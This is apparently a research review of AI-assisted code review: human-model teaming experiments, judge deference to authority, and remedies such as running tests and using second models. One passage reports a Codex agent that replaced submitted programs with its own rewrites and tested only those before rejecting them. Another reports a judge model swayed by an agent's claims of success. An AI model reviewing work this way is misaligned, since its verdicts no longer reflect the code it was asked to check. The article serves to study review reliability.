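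The closest evidence of deference comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studied judges that could run code and inspect the files an agent had worked on. The researchers gave the judges a confident statement about the result of an earlier screening. The statement had no bearing on whether the agent had succeeded, so they could attribute any change of verdict to it. Some statements pointed towards success and others towards failure, and the tasks included SWE-bench Verified. The researchers found that a confident authority could make judges abandon a correct verdict, and concluded that the cause was deference, not a lack of information.

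That experiment tested deference to a verdict that somebody had supposedly already given. In ordinary work, an earlier screening usually carries some information, so giving it weight is not always a mistake. The statement was about the agent's success, so the result doesn't show that fluent code or a model's name would have the same effect. The result applies most directly to systems with several reviewers, where a second model that reads the first one's approval may no longer give an independent opinion.

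## Do people with a model critic find more bugs than people alone?

Many teams show a model's review to a person, who then decides what to do with the code. This should work well if people and models miss different bugs. Two groups of researchers tested the idea in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family. People wrote more complete reviews with a model's help in one experiment, but found no more of the planted problems with it in the other. In both experiments, a person and a model together did not clearly find more than the better of the two alone.

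### Contractors with a pre-filled critique

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to review ChatGPT's code, sometimes alone and sometimes with help from CriticGPT, the critic that OpenAI trained mainly on planted bugs. The contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because a task was broken or not in English.

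For the assisted reviews, the researchers pre-filled the contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique. The contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones. Other contractors then rated all the critiques without knowing their source. The raters could see a description of the known bug and judged, among other things, whether a critique was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem.

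People with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques by people alone. The paper's bar charts for these results have no printed values, so the ranking of the three arrangements is clearer than the size of the differences.

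The way contractors used the critiques helps explain this pattern. They started from CriticGPT's critique, so an assisted review was as comprehensive as the model's before they changed anything. They mostly deleted comments, which could remove false problems but could not reveal bugs that CriticGPT had missed. Even so, teams of contractors and CriticGPT achieved a better balance between real and false problems than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of its search.

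McAleese and colleagues write in their abstract that the teams caught "similar numbers of bugs" to the model, but the results they present for teams are ratings of comprehensiveness, not counts of known bugs caught.

OpenAI's announcement has a similar problem. It opens by claiming that people helped by CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which readers could easily take to mean that they found more bugs. Further down, it explains that a second trainer preferred the assisted critique more than 60% of the time. On programs with natural bugs, the paper gives the figure as 60.4% (95% interval about 56% to 65%), where 50% would mean no preference. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to human ones about as often (62.8%), so the preference figures don't show that adding a person improved on the model.

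McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people identify correct programs. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The critiques came from the early critic, which could not spot such bugs itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether a better critic would help.

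### Developers with GPT-4's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in Java and Python versions of six small programs, including a stopwatch and a to-do list, that were between 75 and 528 lines long. Only about 14 issues affected what a program did. The others included duplicated code, overlong functions and documentation that didn't match the code.

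Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different arrangement. In one, they worked from scratch. In another, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence prompt. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but told the developers that a tool had generated it. When given a review, developers could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. The researchers analyzed 24 reviews from each arrangement, matched by program.

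| | People alone | GPT-4 alone | People given GPT-4's review | People given the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 42% (mean) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of all kinds reported (mean) | 7.7 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | – | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | – | 3.7 | 3.8 |

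Developers who started from GPT-4's review found no more of the planted issues than developers working alone. The developers with GPT-4's review reported about four more issues per review, but many were minor. Two outside developers, who agreed only modestly with each other, rated severity from 1 to 3. On average, they gave the planted issues 2.2, other issues that people found unaided 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 raised 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of the hexadecimal (base 16) the user had asked for.

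Neither kind of automated review saved time. Reviews took longer on average with help, although the difference was not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that even a correct automated review adds work, because people must read each comment and check it against the code.

The experiment was small, so it can't rule out a useful benefit or a harmful effect. In the researchers' regression, GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. If people alone find 50% of issues, the rate with GPT-4's help could be anywhere from 33% to 66%. The regression has no term for the individual developer, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The evidence is even weaker for functional bugs, which make a program give wrong results, because the experiment included only about 14 of them.

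### Did the developers stop looking?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's review drew developers' attention to the places it mentioned and away from the rest of the program. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Assisted reviewers kept an average of about 7.1 of GPT-4's issues. Subtracting these from the average total they reported leaves about 4.7 issues that they added themselves, compared with the 7.7 that unaided reviewers reported.

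These figures fit the idea that people searched less. But GPT-4 may have mostly listed issues that the developers would have noticed anyway, leaving them less to add even if they searched just as hard. Several developers also started from the same GPT-4 review of a program, so their comments were bound to cluster on the same lines.

If people and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, GPT-4 would have found 42% and people would have found half of the remaining 58%, for a rough total of 71%. The actual median for the combination was 50%. The gap could exist because people searched less when they had GPT-4's help, because people and GPT-4 notice some of the same issues, or both.

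The results with the complete review are the best reason to expect current models to help more. Developers kept nearly all of its correct findings, so a model that found more of the issues would probably have raised their total. But the complete review contained no false findings, so this condition did not test whether people can tell a real bug from a hallucinated one. Developers also kept an average of 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews.

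### Why the two experiments disagree

The biggest difference between the studies may be how good the model was compared with the people. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors did, so a contractor who adopted its comments was likely to catch more. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 found slightly fewer planted issues than the developers did on their own.

CriticGPT's special training explains only part of this, because ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors. The people and the tasks must matter too. McAleese and colleagues noticed that their contractors sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular Python library works. Tufano and colleagues recruited more experienced people and chose programs that any seasoned developer could understand.

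The material also suited CriticGPT better. It reviewed short answers with planted bugs of the kind it had trained on. GPT-4 reviewed whole programs in which most of the planted issues concerned maintenance, and it had no instructions about which kinds of problem mattered most.

Finally, the two studies measured success differently. OpenAI's raters judged whether a critique was comprehensive and which one they preferred, while Tufano and colleagues counted planted issues. Tufano's assisted developers also reported more problems than unaided ones, and raters might have preferred their longer reviews. The two studies might have disagreed less if they had used the same measure.

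### Newer experiments

We found no experiment that compares the bugs people find when given a current model's review with those found by an unaided group. In their October 2026 paper on CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues warned against trusting model reviews too much, but they still relied on Tufano's 2024 experiment and a pull-request study from the same year. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that about 40% of the extra issues ChatGPT raised were meaningful, but left experiments on cooperation between people and models for future work.

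Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. In May 2025, they recruited 34 people online who knew Python, about half of whom worked as developers. Each person decided whether to accept or reject nine small changes to an open-source project, with advice from GPT-4o. Some of the advice was only a verdict, some also gave reasons, and some added explanations linked to particular pieces of code.

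People agreed with the advice 67% of the time when it gave only a verdict, 89% when it also gave reasons, and 77% when they saw the fullest version. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically clear. Because of a mistake in the random assignment, some changes appeared more often with one kind of advice than another, which may have affected the results.

People said they trusted the fullest explanation most, but they did not follow it most often. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to question. Only people who had seen the fullest explanation expressed doubt about the model's reasoning or disagreed with it.

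GPT-4o's verdict always matched the project's actual decision, so a person who agreed with it was also right by the study's standard. Reasons therefore seem to make people more willing to accept good advice. Since nobody received bad advice, the experiment can't show whether reasons would also make people accept a wrong approval. It also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the advice improved decisions.

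### Does a clean review make people miss more?

A model that approves a buggy program without comment gives the person reviewing it no hint of the bug. The approval could also lead them to look less carefully and approve the program themselves. I found no experiment that tests this by comparing how many bugs people find with and without a model review that reported no problems.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 reported no issues in the Python stopwatch program, which contained four planted ones. But only about two people would have started from that review, because the 24 assisted reviews were spread over 12 programs.

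Experiments on related topics don't settle this question. Tufano and colleagues describe one by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing existing review comments. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a trusted reviewer reports nothing. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 people reviewing code that was either labeled as written by a language model or unlabeled. The label concerned who wrote the code, so the experiment did not test trust in a model's review.

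People who rely too much on a model could still find more bugs than people alone. Suppose people alone find 50 out of 100 bugs and a model points out 60. If people still found half of the 40 that the model missed, the total would be 80. If clean reviews made them so careless that they found only a tenth of those 40, the total would be 64, which is more than people find alone but 16 fewer than they could have found with the model.

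With a weaker model that reported only 42 bugs, the same carelessness would lower the combined total to about 48, slightly fewer than people find alone. This example assumes that people act on every real bug the model reports. It also assumes that the bugs the model misses are no harder for people to find than the others, which may be too optimistic.

### What developers report at work

Studies in companies cover more realistic work, but they mostly measure opinions and workload instead of bugs caught. In the largest, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there during the study.

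Of those who answered the relevant questions, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. But 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. A developer could reasonably give all three answers, but they don't measure how many bugs got through, because developers can't report bugs that neither they nor the model noticed. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

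When they saw AI comments on a change, 89% of respondents had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Checking protects against hallucinated bugs, but not against bugs the model never mentioned.

Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads led people to adopt AI, rather than AI making the work harder. Among those asked to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said less often. The 47% may have been trusting the model or may have had too much code to read, so over-reliance is difficult to identify from a survey.

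*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving reviewers a model's help. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and for the other, it only answered questions. The developers generally preferred getting the model's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes.

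One participant worried about concentrating on the model's suggestions and said "maybe I could miss something else". Another guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool. The researchers didn't count bugs, so their study can't show who was closer to the truth.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects at Beko, a maker of home appliances. A bot based on GPT-4 had reviewed 1,568 of them. Pull request authors marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as resolved, the label for suggestions they had implemented. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after Beko introduced the bot. Most of the 22 people who answered a general survey thought code quality had improved slightly.

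The share of comments that developers act on varies widely between studies. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Developers at Beko had to give every comment a status, and Cihan and colleagues note that some may have chosen "resolved" without making a change.

One respondent to the Beko survey warned that human reviewers might assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Human comments per pull request barely changed overall, from 0.31 to 0.28, but in one project they fell from 0.37 to 0.08, while the average closing time dropped from about six hours to three. We would expect this if people had left the reviewing to the bot, but simpler code changes or a different team routine could have had the same effect. In another project, human comments doubled.

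The subjects that models comment on could also affect what people notice. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI-generated reviews with human ones. Security made up 19.1% of the human reviews but only 2.0% of the AI ones, and the share for correctness and reliability was 43% lower in the AI reviews. Engineers acted on AI and human comments about these subjects at similar rates. If people tend to focus on what a model flags, as Tufano and colleagues believe, such reviews could draw their attention to coding conventions when the serious problem is elsewhere.

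*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human reviews in open-source AI projects and found that reviewers left fewer inline comments per thousand changed lines over time. The decline also appeared in changes with no detectable use of AI, and the researchers did not test whether model reviews had caused it.

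## What makes reviewers miss fewer bugs, and at what cost?

The experiments with human reviewers give little reason to expect people to catch the bugs a model misses, so researchers have also tried to improve the model's review. They have let the model run code, made it search longer, added a second model and tried tools built for security work. Most of these changes catch more bugs, but many also produce more complaints, and few of the studies counted how many of the extra complaints were false.

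### Running the code

The simplest approach is to run the examples in the requirement and show the reviewer the results. Farrag did this for the six reviewers of short functions, listing what the program returned for each example, what it should have returned and whether the two matched. False acceptance fell from about 0.8% to 0.3%. Twenty-two wrong approvals became rejections, and five correct rejections became approvals. This removed more than half of the misses, but there had been only about 30 in more than 3,600 judgments.

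False rejection fell by 1.5 points with the original labels, but with the corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, the results seemed to raise false rejection by 2.4 points, although part of the increase may come from a change in how Farrag accessed the model. Running a few examples takes little compute, but somebody has to extract them correctly, and Farrag's first attempt gave reviewers faulty or incomplete results for 389 of the 1,036 programs. Some requirements contain no examples.

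Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of the Python programs and let it choose what to run. The agent approved none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The six reviewers without tools rejected 8.8% of correct programs on the same benchmark.

It isn't clear that running code caused either result. Those six reviewers already approved almost no buggy programs, and GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same company, rejected 16.8% of the correct programs without any tools. The agent also rarely tested the code it was judging. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only that. It ran the submitted program in one review, and in the other two nothing would run. All 171 reviews ended in rejection, so the agent had probably reached its verdict before it ran anything.

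Jin and Chen's original study included a filter that makes the missing comparison. It runs the submitted program and the reviewer's fix on the same tests and model-generated inputs. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. The filter saves developers time by reducing false rejections. In Farrag's replication, it overturned 62 of the 195 false rejections, which lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. But it also overturned 11 correct rejections, so it let more bugs through and the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

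### Giving the reviewer checked evidence

Guo and colleagues tested how much weak reviewers improve when they are given test results. Six older or smaller models judged GPT-5.4's attempts at SWE-bench tasks, first from the summary with unchecked suggestions and then from a version that included results from the benchmark's official tests.

GPT-4.1 reviewed 122 attempts. With the unchecked summary, it caught 69% of the defective ones and wrongly rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. With the test results, it judged all 122 correctly. Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, caught 70% and wrongly rejected 75% with the summary, but caught 98% and wrongly rejected none with the test results. Five of the six models improved both in catching defective attempts and in accepting good ones.

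These scores are a ceiling because the labels came from the same tests, so a reviewer given a failing test result in effect has the answer. Even so, Llama, the smallest model, sometimes misread the results. On a separate set of correct patches, some of its rejections cited failures in the official tests, although the evidence it was given showed that those tests had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that a program act on a clear test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

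A team reviewing a new change has no official tests, so the researchers also built a sequence of checks that a team could run:

1. Reject the attempt if it changed no code.
2. Reject it if static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds an error that the patch introduced.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behavior, and keep the test only if it fails on the old code. Then run it on the patched code, accepting the patch if it passes and rejecting it if it fails.
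4. Send anything still undecided to Llama, which votes five times and may abstain.

The second step ignores pre-existing errors because, during development, such errors had led the system to reject correct patches. The third step discards tests that would have passed anyway.

The sequence caught 76% of the defective attempts among the 121 tested, but it also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. The automatic checks settled only 36 cases. Llama received the other 85 and caused 19 of the 21 false rejections, so a stronger model in the last step might do much better, though nobody has tried one. The generated tests were also weak. Attempts that failed one were defective 82% of the time, but passing one was almost no evidence that an attempt was acceptable, since only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, compared with 26% of all attempts.

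Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that combining tests with reading works better than using either alone. A coding agent made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and a verifier picked one. The first verifier ran the project's existing tests and counted how many new, model-written tests each patch passed. The second, a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters, read each patch and the record of the agent's work, then estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

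The agent's first attempt was right on 34.4% of tasks, and at least one of the 26 was right on 64.4%. The verifier that ran tests picked a correct patch on 43.7% of tasks, and the one that only read did so on 42.8%. The combined verifier reached 51.0%. It kept the patches that the reading model rated highest and ranked them by

number of generated tests passed + reading model's estimate

The estimate is always between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. Such ties were common. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Keeping only patches with high ratings from the reading model limited the harm from these tests.

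When the reading model approved one wrong patch, it gave most attention to passages where the agent claimed success, such as "Ensured edge cases are handled". Removing the agent's commentary lowered the model's success rate only from 42.8% to 41.4%, while removing the whole record of the agent's work lowered it to 37.6%, so the commentary was not the model's main source of information.

The agent was much weaker than current ones, and picking the best of 26 patches is easier than deciding whether a single patch is good enough. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that the quality of models that judge patches by reading them also depends on how accurately they classify individual patches and how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and that earlier work had mostly tested how well they choose between patches.

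### Searching harder

Yang, He and colleagues compared several ways to spend more on a review, using CRBugBench and again counting only the first five findings.

Changing the prompt gave the best value. The standard prompt told models to report only important findings, while the alternative asked for a comprehensive list ranked by severity. The alternative raised Claude Opus 4.8's recall by 5.8 percentage points, from 58.3% to about 64%, and increased the cost of its reviews by 10%. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 5.3 points and reduced the cost of its reviews by about 10%.

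This prompt doesn't seem to have made the models explore more, though the paper's abstract describes it as nudging them to. Measured in tokens, Opus 4.8 took in about as much text as before and Sol took in less. The reviews did grow, with Opus 4.8 going from 2.8 findings per review to 4.7. That is about 27 extra findings for each extra known bug in the first ten findings. Some of the other extra findings may be real bugs that nobody had recorded, but a developer would have to check them all.

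Such prompts did not help the newer Claude Opus 5. Its recall fell by a little under one point, while its reviews grew from about 6 findings to 10. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that developers have trained newer models to do what such prompts used to encourage. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 with the standard prompt raised recall by 13.6 points, more than any change of prompt did, at 1.7 times the cost.

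Using several agents cost much more. In the most effective arrangement, five copies of Sol reviewed each change independently and another agent combined their findings. Recall rose by 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost, and the average review took 25 minutes instead of four and a half. When a second agent refined the first one's review, recall rose by 2.2 points at about twice the cost. When one agent split the work among helpers, they found more of the bugs that people had discovered after the change was merged, but fewer of the bugs that people had caught before then.

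More reasoning produced the largest gain. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of bugs at low effort and 57% at maximum effort, which cost 23 times as much. One setting lower, at extra-high effort, it already found 56%, and a review cost about 60 cents. The Claude 5.5 models that reviewed Django patches also approved fewer incorrect patches at higher effort, with diminishing returns for Opus.

### Bringing in a second model

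A reviewer model from another company may notice mistakes that the model that wrote the code would repeat. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model drafted solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems. A reviewer then read each problem and draft, without running any code, and returned a final program. The researchers ran hidden tests on both the draft and the final program.

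| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 44 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 31 cents |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 39 cents |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 38 cents |

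The final program was therefore more correct when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5 and less correct when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude. This does not show that the improvement came from using a different model as the reviewer, because Claude was also the better programmer, and GPT-5.5 improved almost as much by reviewing its own drafts (15 more correct programs, against 21 with Claude as the reviewer). Claude without a reviewer did better than any pairing that included GPT-5.5, and cost 23 cents a task.

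Some of the fixes were trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the answer. The damage came from rewriting, as on one problem where GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution with a new design that failed. The prompt required a complete program every time and did not include a step for deciding first whether the draft needed changing. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that step, which might prevent some of the damage.

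*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how far two reviewers' findings overlap. Claude had written 30 items in Korean, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, and 35 of those (41%) were found by both. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 between them, so they tended to miss the same ones.

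The mixed pair found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. It did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. Song had no raw output for the Claude reviews. The program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords, but most of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings. On the code items alone, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4.

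SecPRBench, the collection of security flaws in large projects, gives stronger evidence on real code. Grok 4.6 alone found 78.1% of the flaws. Grok, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 89.8%, but all eight models together found only 91.3%. With three models, a developer would have to read almost ten findings per change, including duplicates, instead of about three. The three reviews would cost about $8.80 instead of $3.20. Yang, Yang and colleagues ran each model only once, so it isn't clear how many flaws three runs of Grok would have found.

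Merging the reviews can lose some of this benefit. In CRBugBench, merging reviews from three different models raised recall by 2.5 points over a single review by Sol, while merging three reviews by Sol raised it by 3.5 points. The merged list from the three different models was barely longer than a single review by Sol, so the merging agent may have dropped real bugs that only one model had found.

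### Two security tools, with opposite results

Yang, Yang and colleagues also ran two of their models inside tools designed for security review. In each comparison, they kept the model and its effort setting the same.

Reviewing with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5% and cost about five times as much as the ordinary review. The plugin found nine flaws that the ordinary review missed, but it missed 31 that the ordinary review found, and for 21 of those it reported nothing at all. It limited the review to the latest change and the code directly supporting it, and it ruled out long builds and tests. The benchmark did not measure false alarms, which may be fewer when a tool reports less.

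Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished. The cost of a typical review rose from 35 cents to $3.65, and the time from one minute to almost eight. Findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4, which is about 77 extra findings for each additional known flaw it caught, although some may describe other real flaws.

Defending Code found six flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary reviews, but each of those six reports listed 14 to 32 findings. It was no more likely than the ordinary review to put the known flaw first, so a developer who reads only the top finding would gain little. The two comparisons used different models, so they don't show how the tools would compare on the same model.

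### Noticing a bug or deciding that it matters

A reviewer that never notices a bug needs different help from one that notices it but approves the code anyway, as often happened with the Django patches. None of these studies measured the two problems separately, so the last column of the table gives the one each remedy seems to address, based on how the remedy works. The gains are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks.

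| Remedy | Change in bugs caught | False alarms or extra findings | Cost | Mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the requirement's examples (Farrag) | False acceptance down 0.5 points | False rejection down 1.5 points, or no clear change with corrected labels | Not reported | Both |
| Coding agent that can run code (Farrag) | Approved 0 of 157 buggy programs | Rejected 18.2% of correct programs | Not reported | Unclear |
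| Official test results (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 from 69% to 100% | False rejection from 62% to 0% | Not available for new changes | Deciding |
| Generated tests, then a weak reviewer (Guo and colleagues) | Caught 76% | Rejected 66% of acceptable attempts | Not reported in full | Deciding |
| Tests combined with reading (Jain and colleagues) | Correct patch chosen on 51% of tasks, up from about 43% | Not measured | 26 attempts per task, plus tests | Choosing between patches |
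| Prompt for a comprehensive list (Yang, He and colleagues) | Up 5.8 points for Opus 4.8, none for Opus 5 | About 2 more findings per review for Opus 4.8 and 4 for Opus 5 | 1.10 times for Opus 4.8 | Deciding |
| Five merged reviews (Yang, He and colleagues) | Up 4.7 points | About 1 more finding per review | 5.55 times | Noticing |
| Maximum reasoning (Yang, He and colleagues) | From 36% to 57% | Not reported | 23 times | Noticing |
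| Second model rewrites the draft (Xiang and colleagues) | Correct programs up 18.1 points or down 8.6, depending on the order | Broke 5 or 13 correct drafts | 2.3 or 1.7 times | Noticing |
| One review each from two models (Song) | 56.7%, against 42.7% for two reviews by one model | Not measured | Same number of reviews | Noticing |
| Defending Code (Yang, Yang and colleagues) | Up 7.7 points | About 6 more findings per change | About 10 times | Noticing |
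| Codex Security (Yang, Yang and colleagues) | Down 8.3 points | Slightly fewer findings | About 5 times | Neither |

The comprehensive prompt affected what the models decided to report, because they read no more code but left less out of their reviews. It would help a developer who reads the findings, but it might do nothing for a review gate that checks only the verdict. The same doubt applies to every gain in CRBugBench and SecPRBench, since neither required a verdict.

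For a gate, the most promising step is to have a reviewer that suspects a bug write a test for it and run that test on the submitted program. The Codex agent almost never did this. If the program fails the test, the gate could block the change without relying on the reviewer's opinion of the bug's severity. If it passes, that specific complaint is probably wrong, but the program may still have other bugs.

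A test can show what a program does with an unusual input, but not whether anyone needs it to behave differently. This was the difficulty with many of the Django patches. Including a project's conventions in the task gives the reviewer a basis for deciding whether the behavior needs to change.
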